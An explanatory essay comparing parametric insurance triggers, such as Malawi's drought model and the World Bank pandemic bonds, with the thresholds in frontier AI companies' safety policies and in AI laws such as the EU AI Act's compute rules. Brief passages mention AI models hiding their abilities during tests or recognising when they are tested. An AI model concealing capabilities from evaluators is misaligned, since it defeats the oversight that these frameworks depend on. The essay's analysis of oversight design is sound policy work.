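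Jamaica's 2026 bond should pay more often, about once in 26 years. The increase may partly reflect a trigger that is easier to meet and partly a change in how the risk was estimated, because the World Bank used a different modelling firm this time.

### The wrong index, the wrong place and the wrong model

A trigger level that suits the buyer won't help if the index measures the wrong thing. In one of Clarke's examples, insects destroy a crop in a year of good rain, a loss that a rainfall index can't detect at any trigger level. Rainfall can also be a reasonable index but be measured in the wrong place, as when a dry spell hits one farm but not the weather station.

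Malawi's insurance triggers have had problems with both location and modelling. *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a report for the charity ActionAid, describes an earlier scheme whose trigger used a national average of drought. Whenever one part of the country was dry, enough rain fell elsewhere to keep the average from crossing the threshold, so the scheme never paid in its four years, despite droughts.

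In 2015 the government bought a different policy, for $4.7 million, from African Risk Capacity, an insurance scheme set up by the African Union. It depended on a computer model that worked as follows:

1. Satellite data gave the rainfall.
2. The model compared the rain with the water needs of a chosen crop over its growing season.
3. It turned any shortfall into a number of people affected, using fixed data on how vulnerable the population was.
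4. It turned that number into the cost of helping them.

Malawi would receive a share of the modelled cost above $58.58 million, up to a maximum of $30 million.

Malawi's president declared a state of emergency in April 2016, and a month later an official assessment found that 6.5 million people would need food aid. The insurance model's estimate was 20,594. According to African Risk Capacity (2016), the satellite data matched Malawi's own rain gauges. But the model assumed maize that takes 120 to 140 days to mature, while many farmers had switched to a 90-day variety. That variety's season was too short for later rain to make up for a dry spell at the wrong moment. Correcting the crop assumption raised the estimate to about 2 million people and led to a payout of $8.1 million.

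The money arrived in January 2017, but Malawi's plan had assumed it would come in May 2016 so that food distribution could start by August. The whole response was expected to cost $395 million.

African Risk Capacity maintains that the model worked as designed and only the input was out of date. Reeves blames the model too, because it left out the previous year's bad harvest, rising food prices and the stage of growth at which the rain failed. The corrected figure is still less than a third of the official one, although Reeves concedes that the two don't measure quite the same thing. Whether the model or the input was at fault hardly mattered to Malawi, since the payout depended on both.

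The cause of the error matters more to anyone designing a trigger. According to Reeves, an interim review by African Risk Capacity suggested that its staff had concentrated on making the model reproduce past droughts. A trigger can match the historical record perfectly and still be wrong about the present if people have changed what they do since. AI developers face a similar problem whenever they rely on a test they designed for earlier models.

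### Conditions added to suit investors

The World Bank created its pandemic facility after the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, when money was slow to arrive. In 2017 it bought up to $425 million of cover through bonds and similar contracts with insurers. The conditions for a payout differed by disease, and an outbreak had to meet all the conditions for its disease.

Then Ebola broke out again in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. By the time GlobalCapital published *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet*, there had been 3,243 cases and 2,169 deaths, but the bonds paid nothing because the disease had not killed enough people in any other country. The facility did send $61.4 million from a more flexible pot of cash to fight this outbreak and an earlier one, according to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020).

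COVID-19 easily met the condition on spread, but the contract also required 12 weeks to pass from the start of the outbreak, which the World Bank dated to 31 December 2019. Two days before the 12 weeks ended, the World Health Organization had counted 12,784 deaths in 187 countries and territories, according to Euromoney. Cases in poorer countries also had to be growing exponentially. The calculation agent needed two weeks of data to check this, and it reported in mid-April that every condition had been met. The facility allocated the money on 27 April and finished transferring it at the end of September, so paying out the money took longer than waiting for the trigger.

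The World Bank points out that the poorest countries had only 0.62 percent of the world's reported cases when the conditions were met, so on that view the money came early for the people it was meant to help. The payout also exceeded the $107.2 million that donors had paid in premiums. Both are fair points, but countries with few tests report few cases, and donors can't have counted on a pandemic to make the purchase worthwhile.

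It isn't certain how far investors were responsible for the extra conditions. Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020) describes the long list as a balance between investors' wish to keep receiving interest and the Bank's need to release money. Michael Bennett of the World Bank told Reuters that the bonds were for cross-border events, which is a reasonable purpose for pandemic insurance. But the condition on spread meant that a country could suffer a terrible epidemic mostly within its borders and not be paid.

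Researchers could have foreseen this from past outbreaks. Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank pandemic bond instrument fails in COVID-19 response* (2020) cites a 2017 paper by Clare Wenham, in which only two of 60 cases would have led to a payment. That would be a miss rate of 97 percent, but only if the facility was meant to cover all 60 cases. The same difficulty arises with Beryl.

### How large the mismatch is across many buyers

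Famous failures are weak evidence of how often triggers miss, because few people write reports about policies that paid when they should. For example, African Risk Capacity policies paid Senegal, Niger and Mauritania $26 million after a drought in 2014.

Cummins, Lalonde and Phillips (2004), in *The Basis Risk of Catastrophic-Loss Index Securities*, simulated hurricane losses for 255 insurers that covered most of the insured homes in Florida. They compared contracts that paid on an insurer's own losses with contracts that paid on an index of losses for the whole state or for regions within it.

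Regional indices could protect all but the smallest quarter of insurers almost as well as contracts based on their own losses. The statewide index worked well only for insurers with a very large market share or business spread widely across the state. Malawi's national average had the same weakness. But the study used simulated losses, so it can't show how much damage a mistaken assumption like the one about Malawi's maize would do.

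Paying on actual losses removes the mismatch, but the usual objection is moral hazard, which means that people take less care to avoid a loss once somebody else will pay for it. Under an index contract, the buyer keeps whatever it saves by being careful, because its own behaviour doesn't change the payment. *Moral Hazard, Basis Risk, and Gap Insurance* (Doherty and Richter, 2002) treats the choice as a trade-off between moral hazard and the mismatch, and shows that a buyer may do better by combining index cover with a separate policy for some of what the index misses.

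### What the remedies cost

A buyer can use more than one index. Jamaica has separate policies for wind and rain with the Caribbean fund. After Hurricane Melissa, the wind policy paid $70.8 million and the rain policy paid $21.1 million, according to the World Bank's *Jamaica preparedness delivers after devastating hurricane* (2025). The buyer pays a premium for each policy, and a single contract with two indices also needs a rule for combining them.

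Suppose a contract uses two indices, each of which misses a third of losses and gives a false alarm in a sixth of good years, and their errors are independent. If either index can trigger payment, the contract misses 11 percent of losses but pays in 31 percent of good years. If both are required, it pays in 3 percent of good years but misses 56 percent of losses. The pandemic bonds required every condition to hold, which reduced false alarms but increased missed events. In practice, errors are rarely independent, because the same unusual storm can cause errors in both indices, so a second index usually helps less than in this example.

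Jamaica's layered cover, a mix of savings, credit and insurance, let it cope with Hurricane Beryl without a payout from its catastrophe bond. But this approach requires the government to hold idle cash and repay whatever it borrows, and a poorer country may not be able to build up the lower layers.

Gap insurance pays when there is a loss and the index policy has paid nothing. Clarke shows that even a refund of the premium would change the most cautious buyer's decision. In the earlier example, the refund would raise the worst outcome from nothing to $50, the same as without insurance. But somebody then has to confirm the loss. Clarke doubts that a formal insurer could do this cheaply for small farmers, and suggests that local groups might manage it because their members know whose crop has failed.

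A second check on the ground could also correct the index itself. Reeves recommends a reserve fund and a set procedure for reviewing decisions not to pay, neither of which Malawi had. African Risk Capacity had to investigate, survey farmers, amend the policy after the drought and get its members' approval. It denies that it negotiated the payment. Even so, the episode shows that reopening such a contract is awkward, because its main attraction is that its terms are fixed. The German government, one of the scheme's main backers, insisted at the time that the case must not set a precedent for negotiating payouts. Corrections may also only add payments, since it is hard to imagine an insurer asking a poor country to return money after a false alarm.

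Ahmed and Rambarran propose combining measurements with a "soft" condition such as a declared state of emergency, as a World Bank credit line for disasters already does. This works better for credit than it would for a bond. A government has to repay a loan, so it has some reason not to declare an emergency lightly. If the declaration released investors' money instead, it would lose most of that reason, and investors would charge for the risk.

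### Gaps in ordinary policies

Sellers of parametric insurance often reply that ordinary policies have basis risk too. An article in Insurance Journal lists deductibles, limits on particular kinds of damage, exclusions and poor claims handling, any of which can leave policyholders with less than they expected. Clarke's model partly supports the comparison. A farmer who loses a crop and receives nothing is equally badly off whether the reason is a distant weather station, an exclusion or a bankrupt insurer, so all three count towards r, the probability of a loss with no payout.

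But the reply doesn't show that the gaps are equally large. Clarke notes that failures to pay may be rare for ordinary insurance in countries with good regulation, and much more common for index policies. Ordinary policies also have few false alarms, because they pay only after a loss. A homeowner who thinks an insurer has wrongly applied an exclusion can ask for another inspection of the house, but an inspection wouldn't help under a parametric contract.

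## What sets off the commitments in AI companies' safety policies?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind require stronger safeguards when they conclude that a model would let somebody do something described in their policies, such as build a known biological weapon. Test scores are part of the evidence, but no published score determines the conclusion. By contrast, AIR Worldwide could calculate Mexico's payment for Hurricane Patricia from a published table of pressures.

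The table gives each company's main thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for cyberattacks. The Anthropic entries come from the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July. The OpenAI entries come from its April 2025 framework, which the company was still applying in September 2026. The Google DeepMind entries come from the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. That version was the second revision in sixteen months, so the wording may have changed again.

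| Threshold | What the model must make possible | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical training get significant help in making or obtaining a chemical or biological weapon and using it | Filters on the model's answers, exemptions for trusted users, constant testing for ways round the filters, security controls |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team manages without a world-leading specialist it would otherwise have to recruit | At least the same protections over a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers |
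| OpenAI, biology, "High" | A novice gets meaningful help in creating a known threat | Stronger security, and safeguards against misuse before release |
| OpenAI, biology, "Critical" | An expert develops a highly dangerous new threat, or the model runs the whole process of making a threat without human help | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI, cyber, "High" | Attackers can work on a much larger scale, for example because the model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | As for biology, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
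| OpenAI, cyber, "Critical" | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a goal alone | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, biology and cyber | Attackers get enough help to add to expected harm on a severe scale | Stronger security, and a reviewed argument that the safeguards are adequate before general release |

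Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months with its test results and any other evidence it considered, but it doesn't specify which tests set off its commitments. OpenAI starts with automated tests and can follow them with "deep dives", which include attempts by experts to misuse the model, laboratory studies and work by outside evaluators. Its biological tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to release.

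All three companies make the final decision internally, so each is in effect its own calculation agent. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and then inform the board.

### Baselines and small changes of wording

Like OpenAI's threshold for novices, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons has a fixed baseline, in this case a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This stops the threshold from rising as models improve. If testers compared each model only with the one before, small gains could add up to a very dangerous model without any single release seeming to add much.

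Anthropic has changed its novel-weapons threshold once. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), from February, applied the threshold to a model that could "significantly help" teams with moderate resources and expert backing cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. A revision in May lowered the required harm to consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, but it also required the model to "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise, which is a stricter test than helping. A model that halved a team's work without replacing any specialist might have met the February threshold but not the current one.

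One half of the threshold became easier to meet and the other half harder, so nobody can work out the net effect from the text. Anthropic said it made the change to follow the threat more closely. The new version is more specific. One footnote describes the team as having, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, and another puts the number of irreplaceable specialists in the hundreds. But somebody still has to judge what such a team could have done without the model.

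### Cyberattacks

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached its Critical cyber threshold. It based this judgement on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments.

After further work, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that it now believed Astra met the threshold. Astra was the first model the company had rated Critical.

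Meanwhile OpenAI had tightened its research security because of both Astra and a separate security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold, and extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools.

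The September announcement also paraphrased the threshold. The framework requires a Critical model to work "without human intervention" and develop exploits "of all severity levels". The announcement changes the first condition to "without a person guiding each step" and omits the severity levels. A model that needed an occasional hint would fit the paraphrase but not the framework. OpenAI was probably writing for a general audience, and the looser wording is the more cautious one here. But MultiCat's 920-millibar level showed that a lot of money can depend on such a small difference in wording.

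Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, yet the company has extensive cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that its generally available models block most cyber work, including some legitimate work, and that security professionals can apply for one of three tiers of wider access. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that in November Anthropic delayed a release by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive said that the delay could grow "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", a condition that sets a date but doesn't specify how much progress would be enough.

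A company can take precautions that its policy doesn't require, just as an insurer can pay a claim it doesn't owe. Anthropic amended its policy in April to make clear that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. But customers, rivals and governments couldn't have known in advance what would cause the delay or what would end it.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind calls the capability levels it considers dangerous "critical capability levels" and, like the other companies, describes them in words. For each level, it runs "early warning" tests with an alert threshold that a model should reach some way before the critical level. This is meant to catch a model that might otherwise become dangerous before the next round of tests.

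Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025. Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level but that a successor might do so within months, and it sped up its work on safeguards.

How far below the danger level should an alert be? Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at a score of d, that scores rise by at most g points a month, that testers return every t months, and that safeguards take b months to build. A model could score just under the alert level in one round of tests and gain g × t points before the next. It could then gain another g × b while engineers built the safeguards. The alert level should therefore be no higher than

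d − g × (t + b)

If d is 80, g is 5, t is 3 and b is 2, the alert should be set at 55. If progress doubles to 10 points a month, it should be set at 30. These numbers are invented and real scores don't rise this smoothly, but a safety buffer that is adequate one year may be too small the next if progress speeds up.

A lower alert level misses fewer dangerous models but raises more false alarms. That is acceptable if the first response is not very disruptive. Drawing up a plan and testing more often disrupt a company much less than delaying a release, so it makes sense to require them at the low level and the delay at the high level.

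OpenAI similarly uses "indicative thresholds", which are scores it sets in advance for its automated tests. A score above one of these thresholds indicates that a model may already have reached a capability threshold, whereas Google DeepMind's alerts are meant to go off earlier. Even then, OpenAI's internal advisory group reviews the results and can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more research.

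### What the thresholds depend on

The numerical triggers in force at these companies mostly lead to further deliberation. OpenAI's indicative scores prompt a review and Google DeepMind's alerts prompt a response plan, and in both cases people decide what to do next. These triggers are the closest that current company policies come to parametric ones, but they govern the early steps rather than the more burdensome ones.

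The biological and cyber thresholds depend on expert judgment of what an AI model would enable. They resemble a modelled-loss trigger, except that experts' reasoning takes the place of the loss model, and the company works out much of that reasoning after seeing the results.

Some thresholds for AI research are based on the rate of progress. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that such progress took about twenty weeks in 2024. A rate is harder to fake than a test score because it depends on a whole company's output. However, the faster pace must last "several months". If that means three months, OpenAI could produce about three generations of models before the condition was met.

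OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, a superhuman "research-scientist agent", but applying the leading indicator again requires expert judgment. Anthropic's threshold for a doubling of AI progress can also apply based on a forecast. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November filing in which Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold this way.

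Whether a commitment applies can depend as much on how people use a model as on what it can do. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. A model used only as a chatbot could fall outside this threshold but meet it once staff let it help train its successor. OpenAI similarly requires extra safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High cyber capability.

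A model's use should be easier to measure than its capability, because a company's own records show which systems the model can reach. But Anthropic's policy doesn't define "highly relied on" or "extensive access" numerically, and its criteria also include an ability that only tests could reveal.

### What an insurer would find missing

The table compares the Anthropic and OpenAI policies with the parts of an insurance trigger clause. The comparison is an inference from the texts, and neither company presents its policy this way.

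| Element | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Covered event | Present: four descriptions of abilities or uses | Present: two levels in each of three areas |
| Index | Missing: no named tests | Partly present: types of test, but no fixed list |
| Independent data source | Missing | Missing, though outside testers may contribute |
| Level | In words | In words, with indicative scores that the framework does not list |
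| Time of reading | Every three to six months, and when a significantly more capable model comes out | Before any release with a plausible chance of reaching a new threshold |
| Response in steps | Partly present: two biological levels | Present: High and Critical |
| Independent calculation agent | Missing: company executives decide | Missing: company leaders decide |
| Rule for revised evidence | Partly present: later reports review earlier decisions | Partly present: OpenAI reassesses its tests as needed |
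| Fallback for an unreliable reading | Missing | Partly present: a cautious upper estimate if a model may be hiding its ability |
| Reset of levels | No schedule; the board approves changes and Anthropic publishes them | No schedule; OpenAI reviews its categories periodically |

The lack of an index matters most because several other elements depend on it. The parties can't specify which version of a figure counts, or what to use if it is late, until they have agreed on the figure.

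Anthropic can change a threshold whenever its board approves, and has issued five versions of its policy in 2026. The parties to a catastrophe bond, by contrast, agree on any resets before the bond starts. Anthropic publishes each change with its reasons, but outsiders can't assume that today's threshold will still apply to next year's model.

Critics of OpenAI have focused on the same gaps. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, says the framework has little about the level of assurance OpenAI requires and almost nothing about the tests, so readers have to look for them in the reports that accompany each model. It concludes that the framework is a weak commitment.

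The blogger thezvi objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI's framework applies only to dangers the company has named and can measure. The framework sets a threshold for a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Rainfall insurance has a similar gap, because it doesn't cover crops lost to insects. OpenAI also keeps a second list of AI abilities it is still studying, such as acting alone over long periods, and some of them call for extra precautions. But requiring dangers to be measurable will always exclude some of them, and dropping the requirement would produce thresholds that are even harder to check.

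### From numbers to arguments at Anthropic

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, was much closer to an insurance contract. It defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The table shows how some of its rules changed.

| | Version 1 (2023) | Version 2 (2024–25) | Version 3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Anthropic specified them in advance | Anthropic chose them, and had to show that the model was far enough from a threshold | Anthropic chooses them, and reports the results and its reasoning |
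| Timing | Every three months | After six months of improvements, or a fourfold rise in effective compute | A report every three to six months, with extra analyses for some models |
| Safety buffer | Sixfold | An informal estimate of future progress | No stated size |
| Elicitation | For example, 1 percent of compute | Enough to match a likely attacker's effort | No stated amount |
| Safeguards | A list of required controls | Results that the controls had to achieve | A strong argument that the risk is low |

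Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient training methods. A sixfold buffer meant that tests should give a warning while a model's effective compute was still about a sixth of the dangerous level.

Anthropic checked its own compliance after the first year, and its findings are on the page where Anthropic (2026) logs changes to the policy:

- It had finished its latest tests three days late.
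- It had replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy with better ones, although an ambiguous clause may have required it to amend the policy first.
- Some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting a model to reason step by step.
- The tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, because Anthropic's methods couldn't predict a buffer with confidence.

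Anthropic judged that none of these had put safety at serious risk, but decided its policy needed more flexibility and released version 2 in October 2024. It argued that tests chosen in advance might miss new dangers or trigger a warning too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It also stopped treating an early test of autonomy as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, because it no longer thought that level of ability required them. A model that passed the test would now get further study instead.

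SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' safety policies, called the new version of Anthropic's policy a step backwards. It objected that the company had replaced precise thresholds and safeguards with qualitative descriptions, which made it harder for outsiders to hold the company accountable.

Anthropic also had to rely on judgment in February 2026, when it determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". When it released version 3 of its safety policy two weeks later, Anthropic wrote that it could not yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations would settle whether a model had passed a threshold. It would ask for strong arguments instead, though it accepted that developers might have very different ideas of a good argument. It thought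 third parties should eventually decide which arguments are good enough.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows what such an argument looks like. The case that Anthropic's models won't cause a catastrophe through their own bad aims rests on eight main claims, including that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" and that the company has considered enough ways for things to go wrong. The report also lists reasons why the case might fail, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic expects. This gives readers far more information than a pass mark would, but careful readers could disagree about whether the claims hold, and the policy has no rule for settling such a disagreement.

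Malawi's experience supports Anthropic's side, since a test Anthropic set in 2023 could have gone out of date, as the drought model's maize assumption did. The sixfold buffer also shows that nobody can check a numerical rule without a way to measure the quantity.

The three-day delay supports the critics. It was a trivial breach, but Anthropic could identify it because the rule contained a number. If the company now set too small a safety buffer, it would break no written standard. Anthropic has good reasons not to fix its tests years ahead, but they are much weaker reasons not to fix them in the weeks before it tests a particular model. MultiCat's pressure levels applied to one three-year bond, and Mexico used different terms for the next.

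Version 3 still contains many numbers, but most of them concern procedure. Anthropic must publish its Risk Reports every three to six months and share the unredacted text with at least 200 employees. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company has followed the main procedures, but not whether its conclusions about risk were right.

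## What sets off duties in AI law?

Lawmakers have set numerical thresholds in their rules for advanced AI, which company policies mostly lack. The most common threshold is the amount of computation used to train a model. Others are the developer's annual revenue and the deaths or financial damage a model might cause. Revenue and computation are far easier to check than whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" help, but neither measures what a model can do.

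The table gives the main triggers in the EU, California and New York as of early December 2026. Computation is measured in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. The number 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros.

| Law | Trigger | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, presumption | Training took more than 10^25 operations | Notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
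| EU AI Act, designation | The Commission decides that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact | The same, apart from the notice |
| California, SB 53 | Training took more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | Publish safety protocols, report incidents within 72 hours |

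### Amendments, delays and pending bills

*Article 51* of the EU AI Act (European Commission) classifies a general-purpose AI model as posing "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations. Article 55, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, lists the duties of providers of such models.

Both texts date from 27 July 2026 and include the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that did not change the 10^25 figure. According to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, the Omnibus postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, but not the duties for models. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The Commission's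 AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

New York has amended the trigger in its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original test combined 10^26 operations with computing costs above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Hochul signed that version in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments, effective the same day as the law, that define a large developer by revenue instead of computation (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends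 the RAISE Act*). AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* gives the revenue figure as $500 million. The state's financial regulator can write further rules, so the details may still change.

A revenue condition is easy to check because a company's accounts show its revenue. But revenue is a better guide to whether a company can afford to comply than to how dangerous its models are. A start-up with billions from investors and few customers could train the same model as a large rival but avoid the extra duties.

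Federal law could override both states. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they considered too burdensome (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress can override one. A House draft from June would do so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would override state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). After the November elections, Smith expected the patchwork of state laws to survive but thought a federal standard was possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

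### Counting training compute

A developer has to measure its own training compute, as the total is usually called. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell it to count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. For many language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

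Parameters are the numbers that a model learns, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The formula assumes that every parameter is used for every token, which isn't true of all models.

Suppose that a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

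1. The formula gives 6 × (10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^24. The model is just below the EU threshold.
2. Now suppose that an earlier model of the same size wrote 0.6 trillion of those tokens, and that the developer kept only a tenth of what it wrote. The guidelines count the discarded text too, so the developer must add the cost of writing 6 trillion tokens. Writing needs only the two prediction operations, which adds 2 × (10^11) × (6 × 10^12), or 1.2 × 10^24.
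3. The total is 1.02 × 10^25, and the presumption applies.
4. If the developer makes all of the generated text public, the guidelines no longer require it to count the cost of writing it, because nobody could distinguish it from other public text. The total returns to 9 × 10^24.

The model is the same in steps 3 and 4. The exemption is reasonable for a developer that finds such text on the internet, but read literally, it also lets a company get back under the threshold by publishing its own data.

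Developers can instead calculate the number of operations from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. At half the top speed the guidelines use for Nvidia's H100 chip, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 operations in about 23 days and California's threshold of 10^26 in nearly eight months. Since the two methods rely on different records, a regulator could use one to check the other.

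The guidelines accept an estimate if the developer believes it is within 30 percent of the true figure. A developer who believes this could report 9 × 10^24 when the true figure is 1.17 × 10^25 and still comply. Investors in a catastrophe bond would not accept that margin or let the insured party make the measurement.

A company that modifies someone else's model faces a separate test. It normally takes on a provider's duties only if its changes used more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the changes would have to use more than 10^25. Much less training could still change what a model will do. California's threshold counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and modifications as well as the original training, as Future of Privacy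 Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains.

### What a compute threshold catches and misses

The European Commission presented compute as a rough guide to a model's capabilities, never as a measure of danger. *Recital 111*, in the Commission's edition of the Act, calls it "one of the relevant approximations" and describes 10^25 as an "initial threshold", to be adjusted and supplemented with capability tests. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the figure was meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were then developing.

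A large advantage of compute is that developers can estimate it before training starts, because they reserve chips months ahead. Under the guidelines, they should notify the Commission at that point if they plan to exceed 10^25. Capability tests can't be run until there is a model to test. Using compute as a first filter also keeps the burden of a false alarm fairly low, because exceeding 10^25 doesn't stop a release. The developer has to test the model and manage its risks, which any company training on that scale should be doing anyway.

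Critics say the threshold is out of date. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that it reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would soon exceed it. If so, it would no longer single out the most advanced models. According to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), France and Germany had already asked for a higher threshold to spare local firms, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision.

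Better training methods cause the opposite error, in which a capable model falls below the threshold. If such methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a developer could use 1.25 × 10^24 operations to train a model as capable as one that once took 10^25. Raising the threshold, as France and Germany want, would make this error more common.

Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on what it represents. The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models, so the threshold should rise as leading developers use more compute. If it represented a fixed level of danger, it should fall as better methods let developers reach that level with less compute. Unlike OpenAI's definition, the EU's has no fixed baseline, so a new model that only matches the best models of two years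 earlier might escape classification, even if its abilities were just as dangerous as before.

The Commission's examples show that training compute is only loosely related to a model's size or range of abilities. To decide which models count as general-purpose, the Commission uses a lower threshold of 10^23 operations, which it based on eight models with roughly a billion parameters each. Their training compute varies almost ninefold. One with 600 million parameters is above the threshold, at 1.3 × 10^23, while one with 3.8 billion is below it, at 7.5 × 10^22, because the smaller model's developer trained it on far more text. The guidelines also describe a speech-transcription system trained with 10^24 operations that isn't general-purpose, since it can do only one thing.

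Distillation creates a bigger gap. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", and the student can acquire much of the teacher's ability, but the developer need not count the compute that trained the teacher. If the teacher took 5 × 10^25 operations and the student took 2 × 10^24, the student is well under the threshold. The guidelines treat a company's later work on a model as part of the same model, so a company that distils its own model might not avoid the threshold this way, but an outsider could. The low cost of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models drew attention to such weaknesses in early 2025, and the law firm Pinsent Masons published an analysis of what they meant for the EU test.

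The count also leaves out the compute customers use to run the model. Many models give better answers if they can reason for longer or try a problem several times. Two buyers who spend different amounts on the same model can therefore get quite different abilities from it, although the training figure is the same.

A law could instead measure ability more directly. The Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's scientific service, published six studies on how to classify models in its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. One combines scores from existing tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming into a single index, with weights based on a statistical analysis of how the scores vary together. The index would catch an efficient or distilled model that the compute threshold misses. But nobody could calculate it before training, and it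 would stop distinguishing between models once most of them answered nearly every question correctly.

In February 2026 an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold as a priority for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. By April the Commission hadn't committed to a new number. The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary, but sets no date or formula for doing so.

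### The EU's second check

Unlike most parametric contracts, the AI Act includes a way to correct both kinds of error. A developer can try to rebut the presumption if training its model took more than 10^25 operations but the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The Commission can designate a model that has such capabilities but falls below the threshold. The comparison with insurance is an inference, but this arrangement resembles an index policy that also allows field inspections.

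A rebuttal works as follows, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 52* and the guidelines:

1. The developer sends its arguments with its notification, including test results or forecasts of them. It has the burden of proof.
2. Its duties continue while the Commission considers the case.
3. The Commission accepts the rebuttal only if the arguments clearly call the presumption into question. It doesn't count safeguards, because a dangerous model with good safeguards still needs them.
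4. If the Commission accepts, the extra duties end, but the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

The EU rule sensibly keeps the duties in force during a dispute. If the alarm was false, the developer does some unnecessary work, but the dispute can't delay safeguards that turn out to be needed, as an investigation delayed Malawi's drought payout.

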